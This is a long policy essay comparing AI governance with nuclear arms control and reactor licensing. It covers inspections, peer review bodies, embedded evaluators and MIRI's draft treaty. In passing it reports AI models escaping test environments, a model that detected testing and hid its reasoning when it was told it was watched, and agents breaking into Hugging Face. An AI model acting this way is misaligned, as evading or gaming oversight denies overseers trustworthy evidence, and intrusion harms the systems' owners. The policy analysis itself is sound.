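Governments developed the first nuclear weapons and still control them. Private companies build most advanced AI, for profit, and the Foreign Affairs essay argues that they move faster than states can regulate them. Gibbons is more worried about who makes the decisions. An American president can order a nuclear strike alone, but voters chose that president, Congress can impeach, and officers can refuse an unlawful order. The head of an AI company who decides to release a dangerous model was not elected and faces few comparable checks. Gibbons doubts the nuclear analogy but still supports regulation, and she concludes that the same rules should bind every developer.

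Private ownership would not by itself defeat an inspectorate. The IAEA already inspects privately owned reactors, because states bound by the treaty require the companies to comply. The US government can also act quickly against its own developers. On 12 June 2026 it imposed an export control that forced Anthropic to cut off access to its two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to The Straits Times' *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons*. Two weeks later it let a restricted group of American partners use Mythos 5 again. Later that month the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, called the capabilities of such models "akin to digital nuclear weapons". Critics said the government had explained little and had in effect created a licensing scheme.

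Private ownership does change the politics, because companies have trade secrets and can lobby. Belfield recalls that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against a system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared that inspectors would expose their secrets. AI companies would have at least as much to hide from a competitor's government.

A more basic difference is that AI is a general-purpose technology, which is why AI Frontiers calls the nuclear analogy "conceptually flawed". Belfield's answer is to regulate only frontier training runs, and he expected each leading company to carry out one or two a year. This would exempt hospitals and small software firms from inspection, but inspectors at large data centres would still have to tell ordinary work from a secret training run.

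### Fear after Hiroshima

The bombings of August 1945 showed what an atomic bomb could do to a city. The Foreign Affairs essay argues that AI has had no comparable moment to turn fear into political action. It notes that Washington was alarmed by escapes from test environments, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed. But because the incidents seemed remote from most people's lives and did no large-scale damage, it argues that they are unlikely to create lasting pressure for oversight.

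This is plausible, though Hiroshima did less for arms control than the argument suggests. The Baruch Plan failed soon afterwards, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not open for signature until 1968, 23 years after the bombing and six years after the Cuban Missile Crisis. A treaty on AI may take longer, because the danger is disputed, whereas that of nuclear weapons had been demonstrated. The essay nevertheless rejects waiting for a disaster and calls for a system designed for AI, with nuclear history as a starting point.

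Fear can also push governments into a race to build advanced AI, and the nuclear analogy can justify that race as easily as an inspection agency. Gibbons points to a 2024 report in which a commission advising Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire the technology first.

### Which states would be inspected

Many states without nuclear weapons have long resented the Non-Proliferation Treaty for letting five others keep them. Belfield admits that his chip agreement could look just as unfair, especially to large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. He replies that existing export controls give China no way to qualify, whereas any state could qualify under his agreement by meeting the rules. On paper, that makes the agreement fairer than the treaty.

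The harder problem is deciding which countries to inspect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty makes its strictest demands on states without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised weapon states accept safeguards only at civilian sites they choose. Two of those five, the United States and China, have most of the world's AI computing power, so an AI agency would have to begin with them and would miss most of the danger if it copied the nuclear arrangement.

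The threat of losing access to chips would work least well on the United States and China. American companies design most of the leading chips, and the allies that make them depend on the United States for their defence. China already faces export controls and is building its own chips. Belfield thinks China would probably stay out of the agency at first, partly because the United States would suspect Chinese inspectors of spying. The agency he proposes would therefore have the most power over countries that are unlikely to build the first dangerous system.

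A chip agreement could still stop developers who might otherwise move to countries with weak rules to avoid stricter ones, as people move money to tax havens. But it could not settle the race between the United States and China.

### What nuclear safeguards prevented

In 1963 President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons within a decade. Today nine have them. The Foreign Affairs essay attributes much of this difference to causes other than inspection, although supporters of an AI agency often treat it as proof that inspection works. American pressure, backed by security guarantees and threats to withdraw military aid, stopped South Korea and Taiwan. Sweden and Switzerland found the bomb too expensive. Argentina and Brazil gave up their programmes after becoming democracies, and South Africa dismantled six warheads as apartheid ended. India, Israel, Pakistan and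 North Korea built weapons anyway.

Inspection played a part in several of these cases even where it was not the cause. A government that gives up the bomb wants its neighbours to believe it, and the IAEA was able to confirm, for example, that South Africa had dismantled its weapons. Safeguards reassure other countries when a state means to comply. The cases of Iraq, North Korea and Iran show how well safeguards work when a state may not intend to comply.

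Iraq belonged to the treaty, and throughout the 1980s inspectors accounted for the nuclear material it declared. They did not know that it was also running a secret enrichment programme, partly at the nuclear centre they were visiting. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, when the Security Council gave them far wider powers. Much of the secret work came after Israel's 1981 air strike on Osirak, although the Foreign Affairs essay credits Israeli strikes with destroying Iraq's nuclear programme. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared sites. For AI, the Iraqi case means that even with a perfect registry of declared chips, inspectors would have to look for covert compute, meaning chips that a state or company hides from monitoring.

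The inspectors did better in North Korea. In 1992 their samples indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. It refused to let them see two suspected waste sites, and the IAEA reported it to the Security Council. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production in 1994 but collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. The agency had detected the violation 14 years earlier, but no government was willing to do what was needed to stop it.

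Iran is the most ambiguous of the three. It concealed an enrichment plant at Natanz until an opposition group exposed it in 2002. Under a 2015 agreement with six world powers, Iran accepted tight limits on enrichment and some of the most intrusive monitoring any country has allowed, and inspectors repeatedly reported that it was keeping to the main limits. The United States left the agreement in 2018 anyway. Iran then began to exceed the limits and later enriched uranium to 60%. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in 2025, and another war followed in 2026. The inspections worked while the agreement lasted, but they could not make either side keep it.

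The 2015 agreement also gave other governments time to react if Iran abandoned it. American officials estimated that it lengthened Iran's breakout time, the time needed to produce enough uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year. Belfield's scheme would give much less warning. A state with a large, compliant data centre could begin a forbidden training run on the day it expelled the inspectors and might finish in two or three months. Exporters could refuse to sell it new chips, but that would hurt only as the old ones became outdated, perhaps years later.

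In the October 2026 podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda argue that governing AI at home is both harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks. Belfield's plan also starts with national rules. It builds on the reporting requirements in President Biden's executive order, which has been revoked since Belfield wrote.

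## Licensing and peer review as in nuclear power stations

Nuclear power stations can cause disasters, yet governments allow more than 400 reactors to run under supervision. People who want to supervise AI developers, not stop them, therefore compare AI to reactors rather than nuclear weapons. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) compares frontier AI with several hazardous industries and finds nuclear energy the most direct parallel. It likens a takeover by misaligned AI to a reactor meltdown.

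### From application to shutdown order

An American reactor builder can apply to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission either for a construction permit and later an operating licence, or for a single licence covering both. The application covers the design, the site, and security and emergency plans. NuScale, a developer of small reactors, spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labour preparing about 12,000 pages on one design, and the commission's staff took 42 months to review them.

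The owner of an AI data centre could apply in a similar way, by registering its chips, naming its tenants and showing how it would protect model weights from theft. But the regulator would learn little about the models from licensing the building. For a training run, the developer would have to submit a plan stating the computing power, the abilities it expected and the test results at which it would stop. *Certified Safe* (2024), which, like Belfield, favours approval in advance, warns that a company could secretly use an unapproved model internally, or release a different model from the one the regulator had approved. The owner of a power station would find it much harder to replace a reactor without the regulator noticing.

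American applicants show that a plant is safe by submitting a safety analysis and checking it against the commission's detailed rules, while British regulators rely more on the operator's own safety case. In either country, the operator might claim that the fuel will stay cool if the largest pipe breaks, explain which pumps would take over, and support this with calculations and tests. The commission's benchmark for severe damage to a reactor core is less than one accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. At that limit, the 94 American reactors together would have about one such accident a century.

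An AI developer could argue that its model cannot do serious harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would not try. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that regulators might at first only read such arguments to gain experience, then get stronger powers if the evidence of serious risk grows.

At least two resident inspectors work full time at each running plant, with access to the whole site. The commission reassigns them after some years so that they don't get too close to the staff. An inspector in a data centre would mostly see racks, cables and cooling pipes. To supervise training, the inspector would need a desk at the developer's offices and access to its training records, test results and internal use of models.

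The commission ordered Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania to shut down in 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and the plant stayed closed for about two years. But the commission can be reluctant to use its power to close plants. In 2001 its staff drafted an order to close the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for an inspection, but the commission let the plant run until the following February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

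A training run is easier to stop than a reactor, which needs cooling long after it shuts down. The developer can save the weights and resume later. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a government agency that could block or withdraw finished models with unacceptable risks, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. He based the idea on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft.

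### How nuclear operators inspect one another

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse and confused the operators, who worked out the problem in time. The warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island, where a similar valve stuck open in March 1979 and part of the core melted. Public support for building more plants fell from 69% in a 1977 poll to 46% after the accident.

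The operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year, on the recommendation of a panel appointed by President Carter (Claims Journal, *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010). It collects reports of faults and near misses from every plant and circulates the lessons. It has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry (Gallier, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, 2026). The engineers on loan can recognise a badly run control room, and they take what they learn back to their own plants.

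The institute can't fine anyone or close a plant. It relies on the grades its teams give, which affect insurance costs, and on the companies' shared liability for accidents. Under federal law, if one plant has an accident, every other operator may have to pay around $160 million per reactor towards the damages.

These pressures were not enough at Peach Bottom. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's standard history of the institute, describes how its reviewers criticised the plant for years with little effect. Peer review helped to fix the company only after the commission had closed the plant. The institute then told the owner's board that the company's management was to blame, and the top executives left.

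American reactors produced less than 60% of their possible output around 1980 and have produced about 90% since the early 2000s. The country has had no nuclear accident since Three Mile Island, according to the summary of an E&E News report in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman*. The institute probably deserves some of the credit, but the commission also tightened its rules in the same years, and the Davis-Besse plant came close to an accident.

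### Victor's proposal for AI companies

In September 2026 the Los Angeles Times published an article by David G. Victor, a professor of public policy at the University of California San Diego, offering the institute as a model for AI. Victor discloses that he sits on the institute's independent advisory board. He distinguishes two jobs of regulation: learning about new risks and how to avoid them, and punishing companies that break rules. The institute does the first, which he thinks is what AI executives mean when they ask for regulation.

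Victor would start with a small group of large companies in the United States, which could cover most of the frontier market, and expand from there. He doubts the companies would lend one another key engineers, as nuclear operators do, because they would fear losing both the engineers and their trade secrets. The new body would instead hire engineers who worry about AI and pay them well enough to stay.

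The comparison is probably weakest on competition. Most American utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies that lost nothing by helping a utility in another state. In 2010 the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered a similar institute for offshore drilling, and its co-chairman told Claims Journal that such an institute would have to supplement strong federal regulation. The oil industry then set up its safety centre inside its lobby group. AI companies are more like oil companies than like 1979 utilities. Even in nuclear power, several new reactor companies are now reluctant to join the nuclear institute, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026).

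Victor concedes that self-regulation usually works because companies fear disaster and expect the government to step in if they fail. He thinks Washington may no longer be able to threaten intervention credibly, and he doubts that the incidents so far are enough to push the companies into serious self-regulation. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, is more hopeful that the companies increasingly see themselves as one another's hostages.

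By the time Victor wrote, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already planning a joint standards body. Taha's *AI Safety Fears Rise As OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Work On Self-Regulatory Body* reports that they modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American brokers. Aidan Gomez, head of the smaller developer Cohere, called this a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* cites the economist George Stigler's argument that industries usually acquire their own regulation. The industry would control a private body from the start, though it could also capture a state regulator.

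### Amodei's embedded evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outsiders permanent, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. His precedent was banking, where government supervisors work inside large banks. Anthropic committed to this at once, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

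In October Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, company computers, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks and incidents, but it can redact narrow categories of information, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish.

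| | Resident inspectors at a reactor | The nuclear institute's teams | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The government | An association of operators | Anthropic |
| Who learns what they find | The public, except for security matters | The operator; other chief executives see the grade | The public, after redactions |
| What they can stop | The plant, through an order from the commission | Nothing directly | Nothing |

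Victor thinks the embedded evaluators resemble the nuclear institute but lack the independence they need. Anthropic lists economic and operational independence among its four conditions for an evaluator, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). But a company that picks its evaluator can presumably also end the arrangement. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the commitment but wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies' need to protect trade secrets had weakened it somewhat in practice. METR at least has better terms on publication than the nuclear institute, which keeps its reports confidential so that operators will speak freely.

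In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation requiring embedded evaluators, testing and audits. The White House accord of September recommends similar steps but is not binding (see "The bill to pause large models and ban superintelligence"). In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, August (2026) calls for registration of frontier models, legal deadlines for reporting incidents, and audits that cover test environments. August, an AI auditor, says that most organisations she visits keep no records of near misses, whereas nuclear operators have shared theirs with one another since Three Mile Island.

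### The cost of regulating reactors

Opponents of AI regulation see nuclear power as a warning. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, blamed excessive precaution for holding back civilian nuclear power and claimed that slowing AI would cause deaths. Nuclear construction in the United States does have a poor record. The Congressional Budget Office reported in 2008 that 75 American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost about three times their original estimates on average. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and ordered no more for three decades. The two newest reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, finished in 2023 and 2024, cost about $35 billion instead of the planned $14 billion and were seven years late.

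Regulators assume that even a tiny dose of radiation carries some risk, and they require operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". In *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020), the engineer Jack Devanney argues that this rule never establishes when a plant is safe enough. If nuclear power became cheaper, he argues, a regulator could conclude that operators could reasonably afford further precautions. In *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), Guerra and Khlaaf defend the radiation standards against such critics and object that governments are weakening nuclear regulation to power AI data centres. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to decide on new reactors within 18 months. That July the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, made faster licensing a top priority in *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025).

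Regulation accounts for only part of the rise in costs, and researchers disagree about how much. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) found that construction costs, excluding interest, nearly tripled among American reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the Three Mile Island accident. The stricter rules that followed can't explain that rise, though regulators had already been adding requirements in the 1970s. South Korea also licenses its reactors, but its costs fell as its builders repeated similar designs. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) attributed more than half of the American rise between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs such as supervising labour. Some of that supervision was a response to safety rules, so their result doesn't rule out regulation as a cause.

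Other causes helped to stop the orders. Growth in electricity demand slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates made delays expensive. At Vogtle, the commission granted the licence in 2012, and much of the overrun came from unfinished designs, badly made components and the bankruptcy of the reactor's supplier. Regulation clearly made American reactors more expensive, but the claim that it alone stopped their construction is too strong.

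Delay would probably hurt AI developers more than the cost of paperwork. A 42-month review that began only after the chips were installed would use up about 90% of the 3.9 years for which a leading chip typically remains useful for training frontier models. Few AI proposals involve reviews nearly that long. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis suggested up to 30 days of testing before release, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. But nuclear reviews grew longer over decades, so AI reviews that start short may not stay short. People who want frontier AI to slow down may see the delay as a benefit.

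### Supervising what nobody can make safe

People who fear superintelligence object that licensing is too weak. Reactor engineers understand fission well enough to calculate how hot the fuel will get after a pump fails. AI developers have no comparable theory of how a model will behave once it is more capable than the people testing it. An inspector can confirm that a company followed its procedures, but this helps little if the procedures don't work.

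OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 even though its testers had told the company that they could not determine whether it was safe, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*. The model detected about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour proved little. When researchers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less of it. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) predicts that even for the narrower task of using AI inside a nuclear plant, regulators will struggle to get the certainty they require from ordinary safety cases.

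Amodei answers that supervision gives researchers time to learn. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. Nuclear operators also learned a good deal from faults and near misses, but people who fear superintelligence expect no second attempt if the first fails. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei never explains why he believes AI can be built safely, or how Anthropic would notice if it could not.

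A licensing law would have to settle who bears the burden of proof. If developers had to show that a disaster was as unlikely as the commission requires of a reactor, none could do so for a superintelligence today, so licensing would amount to a moratorium. But if the regulator accepted whatever evidence developers could produce, it could have licensed Astra.

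## The draft treaty of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

In November 2025 Scher and three colleagues at MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft treaty that would ban the training of large models. The ban would last until researchers had learned to make superintelligence safe, which might take decades. A licensing law, by contrast, would have a regulator judge each new model. The treaty has fifteen articles, each with a list of precedents, many of them nuclear.

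The agreement accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and puts into legal language what Yudkowsky and Soares ask for in the book. The book's website carries a somewhat different version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose authors admit they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. They describe the numbers in both versions as guesses.

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, had already proposed a treaty built on compute thresholds, which would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above 10²¹. Member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ban's threshold, which Miotti expected to fall as algorithms improved. This draft was harsher than MIRI's in that it banned the possession and use of systems above the ban's threshold as well as their development, so it would have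 taken GPT-4 out of service. But it left many difficult details to be settled later. States would have to report "large concentrations" of chips, with no figure for what counted as large, and would negotiate an inspection agency after signing.

### Limits on training

Article IV of MIRI's agreement sorts training runs by size.

| Size of the run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
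| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, written approval, approved methods only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 21 times as much computation as the ceiling allows, and xAI's Grok 4 about 500 times as much. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because nobody knows at what scale the danger begins, and to leave a margin for better algorithms. They cite as precedents treaties that set limits below what states already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the great powers scrap dozens of warships, and the START treaty of 1991 made the United States and the Soviet Union each give up more than 4,000 warheads. Limiting those weapons was easier in one way, because a ton of warship did not become several times more powerful every few years, as a given amount of computation does when algorithms improve.

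For a training run in the middle band, the developer would hand over its training code and give officials supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing. A university in Brazil would therefore need the consent of two foreign governments to train a model far smaller than GPT-4. Officials could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if its abilities worried them. They could also make exceptions, even above the ceiling, for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

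Companies could keep running the models they already have. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling, and many had published the weights, so a recall would be impossible. Owners could modify an old model with up to 10²³ FLOP of further training.

This leniency assumes that nobody has yet trained a dangerous model, which has become harder to defend. In an August talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, Scher (2025) said that to his knowledge nobody had, but that if somebody had, a ban on training alone would not be enough. Since then OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face. A government that adopted the draft today would probably have to restrict the use of some finished models too, which the authors expect to require more invasive controls.

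### Moving chips into declared facilities

Training limits are of little use if states can hide the chips. Article V therefore requires every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a facility that the state has declared. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together on one task. The rule would therefore cover three ordinary servers in one building with eight H100s each.

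Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state would have to:

1. find every such cluster on its territory;
2. declare the facility where it stands, or move the chips to a declared one;
3. submit a register giving the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers and how they are connected.

States would update the register at least every 90 days. Before moving any AI chips, they would give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials had certified its destruction, so nobody could write chips off and repair them in secret. Owners could keep smaller sets of chips elsewhere, but they could not link them into a larger cluster or rotate them between sites to avoid monitoring. Inspectors would need to be able to reach every declared cluster, perhaps within 12 hours from an international airport.

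Chips and large data centres could remain privately owned. The data centres could stay where they are, with monitoring added, but owners of small clusters might have to send their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, which the notes on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website compare to ordinary cloud computing. Governments could also buy the chips or subsidise the owners' electricity. If inspectors could not establish what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off (for inspection methods, see "How compliance in data centres would be checked").

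Most of these provisions have close precedents in arms control. Under START I, Washington and Moscow exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic weapons. They also agreed to keep long-range missiles away from space-launch sites, which made monitoring easier. Article V of the draft treaty discourages states from mixing AI chips with ordinary computers for the same reason. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared 97 production facilities, and the IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. Scher and colleagues claim only that these cases show governments can adopt such provisions, not that the provisions will work for AI.

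The authors think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Yet a cluster of 1,000 H100s, which inspectors might well miss, could reach the forbidden 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days at the speed the authors assume. The timetable in their appendix also contradicts the article's 120-day deadline. States would register the largest clusters on the first day and those of about 1,000 chips by the tenth, but the smallest only in the second year.

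Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site so that none go missing. A factory that nobody could monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and members would normally refuse to sell such chips to non-members. Taiwan's disputed status complicates this, but nuclear inspections offer a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement with the agency and the United States.

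Because the draft treaty leaves the chips in existence, the breakout time is short. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100s could in about two months do as much computation as was used to train Grok 4. If governments destroyed the chips and dismantled the factories, a state that broke the agreement might need a decade or more. Scher and colleagues keep the chips because people benefit from running existing models, and they trust that inspection and a readiness to enforce the rules would be enough. They mention a stronger safeguard, switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, but leave it out of the draft.

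### A council of two

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. The United States and China would at first be its only members, and each could veto any decision. A technical body would do the daily work. Its director could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it.

Any member can request a "challenge inspection" of a suspected secret site, but the council must approve it unanimously, so China and the United States could each block inspections of their own sites. The institute sees the two powers' vetoes as a recognition of where power lies, but they leave an odd gap in the treaty. The institute modelled these inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which proceed unless three quarters of the council votes to stop them. The version of the draft on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*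 website has a council of 15 states that can order an inspection by simple majority. After a veto, the two powers would still have their satellites, spies and informers, to whom members would offer asylum, and the veto would itself look suspicious. But the draft is based on the premise that the two governments do not trust each other, and its challenge inspections depend on their cooperation.

### How better algorithms would defeat the cap

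Suppose that a group owns 16 H100s, the most it may keep outside a declared facility. At 40% of its peak, each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second, so together they perform

16 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

At that speed the chips would reach the monitored threshold of 10²² FLOP in about 18 days and the prohibited threshold of 10²⁴ in about five years. Scher and colleagues assume lower-precision arithmetic and fuller use of the chips, which gives 7.3 days and two years. Either way, few people would attempt a secret run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

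Algorithmic progress changes the result. If training becomes r times as efficient every year, then after t years the capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take only

10²⁴ ÷ rᵗ

If progress cuts the compute requirement threefold each year, after three years it falls by a factor of 27, to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, and the 16 chips would need 67 days. The group would be breaking the agreement by training without approval, but it would be doing so outside any monitored facility where inspectors could catch it. If the requirement falls sixfold each year, the three-year reduction is a factor of 216. The chips would finish in about eight days, and the run would need no approval because it would use less than 10²² FLOP.

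| Efficiency gain per year | FLOP needed after three years | Time on 16 H100s | Years until the run needs no approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 1.7 × 10²³ | 310 days | 7.8 |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²² | 67 days | 4.2 |
| 4-fold | 1.6 × 10²² | 28 days | 3.3 |
| 5.3-fold | 6.7 × 10²¹ | 12 days | 2.8 |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 8 days | 2.6 |

Scher and colleagues use the rate of threefold a year. It is based on *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), which estimates that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. The uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to gains of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. Dario Amodei guessed about fourfold in January 2025. Sixfold is just above the range in Ho and colleagues' paper, so it is best read as a pessimistic case.

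The average may also be misleading for clusters this small. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the measured gain appears only in very large training runs, and that small models have improved far more slowly. If so, 16 chips would become dangerous later than the table implies. But progress can also be sudden. According to Ho and colleagues, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. Another invention of that kind would deliver about two years of ordinary progress at once.

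Officials could lower the limits to keep pace, but if progress is threefold a year, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to one within about two and a half years to preserve the same margin. After that, it would have to cover gaming computers. The authors doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) uses their agreement as a model to study how such a treaty might end, and agrees that a cap on training computation alone would not pause AI progress.

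### Restrictions on research

Article VIII is meant to slow AI progress itself. It would restrict research that makes general-purpose models substantially more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for spreading a training run over many small sites, and work on better AI chips. Officials would either prohibit each restricted activity or class it as controlled and monitor it. States could not allow anyone to fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate models, would stay unrestricted. The website version is broader, covering any improvement to the methods behind frontier models and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning.

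The authors say such restrictions are normally a bad idea, and the objections are serious. Officials would have to decide whether a discovery is about medicine or about learning in general, and it may well be both. A ban could also cover safety research. Safety researchers helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to guide a model's training, and this technique also made ChatGPT a useful product. In the United States, a ban on publishing would raise First Amendment problems.

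The nuclear precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret as soon as anyone thought of it. In 1979 the government tried to use the law to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule is constitutional. The authors also cite export controls that treated encryption as a weapon until 1996. These show that such a law can be passed, but they are a weaker precedent for enforcing one, because the encryption program PGP spread around the world from 1991 despite them.

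Enforcement of the research ban would rely largely on watching people. The authors estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Governments could also offer them other jobs, as an international centre did for Soviet weapons scientists after 1994. These measures might be manageable for the few hundred, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences and millions know the basics. Scher called verification of the ban one of the plan's weak points.

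A ban on research could slow progress even if some people evaded it. The efficiency gains of the past decade came while thousands of well-paid researchers published freely and tested their ideas on ever larger clusters. The cap on training would deprive them of the largest experiments, and a ban on funding and publication would drive most of them into different work. Progress would probably fall well below threefold a year, although nobody can say how far. The main remaining dangers would be a small group with an unexpected idea and the use of permitted existing models for forbidden research, which inspectors would find harder to detect than the training of a new model.

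### Protective actions

Article XII covers the case in which detection succeeds and the violator refuses to stop. It permits any member state to act on "credible evidence" that a government or anyone else, inside the agreement or outside it, is working towards superintelligence in breach of the rules or is about to. The procedure would run as follows:

1. Except in an emergency, the state first tries measures such as trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.
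2. If these fail, it may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips, disable the facility or destroy the hardware by military force. The action must be necessary and proportionate.
3. It publishes a statement that names the target, explains the purpose and sets the conditions for stopping, either at the start or as soon as security permits.
4. It stops when the coalition certifies that the work has ended, when the target has verifiably surrendered or destroyed its chips, or when the attacking state itself decides that the threat has passed.
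5. The Executive Council reviews whether the action was justified.

The attacker may not annex territory, change the government or take resources, and must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical". The other members promise not to retaliate or treat the attack as aggression. Treaties usually leave such matters unstated, but Scher and colleagues spell them out because they think the agreement depends on deterrence, and deterrence works better when everyone knows the consequences.

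The draft is far more restrained than the airstrike sentence in TIME, but its threshold for force is lower than it looks. Article II presumes that any unauthorised training above the limits aims at superintelligence. A state that secretly trained a model with about a twentieth of GPT-4's computation would meet that definition, and only the requirement of proportionality would protect it from attack. Review would come only after an attack, and the United States and China could each veto a finding against itself. A state that never joined has not promised to refrain from retaliation. Critics of Yudkowsky's article made the same objection, and the draft's only answer is the right of self-defence in the UN Charter (see "Deterrence by threatened sabotage of rival data centres").

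The institute's precedents come from Iran and Iraq. The Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran and lifted most of them after the 2015 agreement. Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly built by the United States and Israel, wrecked many of Iran's centrifuges in about 2010, and air strikes on Iran followed in 2025. In 1998 American and British aircraft bombed Iraq after it obstructed weapons inspectors. These cases show that states do use force against suspected weapons programmes, but they are weaker evidence that force works. Another war with Iran began within a year of the 2025 strikes, and American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stockpile of chemical weapons in 1991, seven years before the bombing.

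### Leaving and ending the agreement

A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" endangered its supreme interests, wording also used in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Before leaving, it would have to disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment or hand them over, and it would still be subject to protective actions afterwards. The drafters had North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear treaty in mind. They admit they found no earlier treaty with exit terms this strict.

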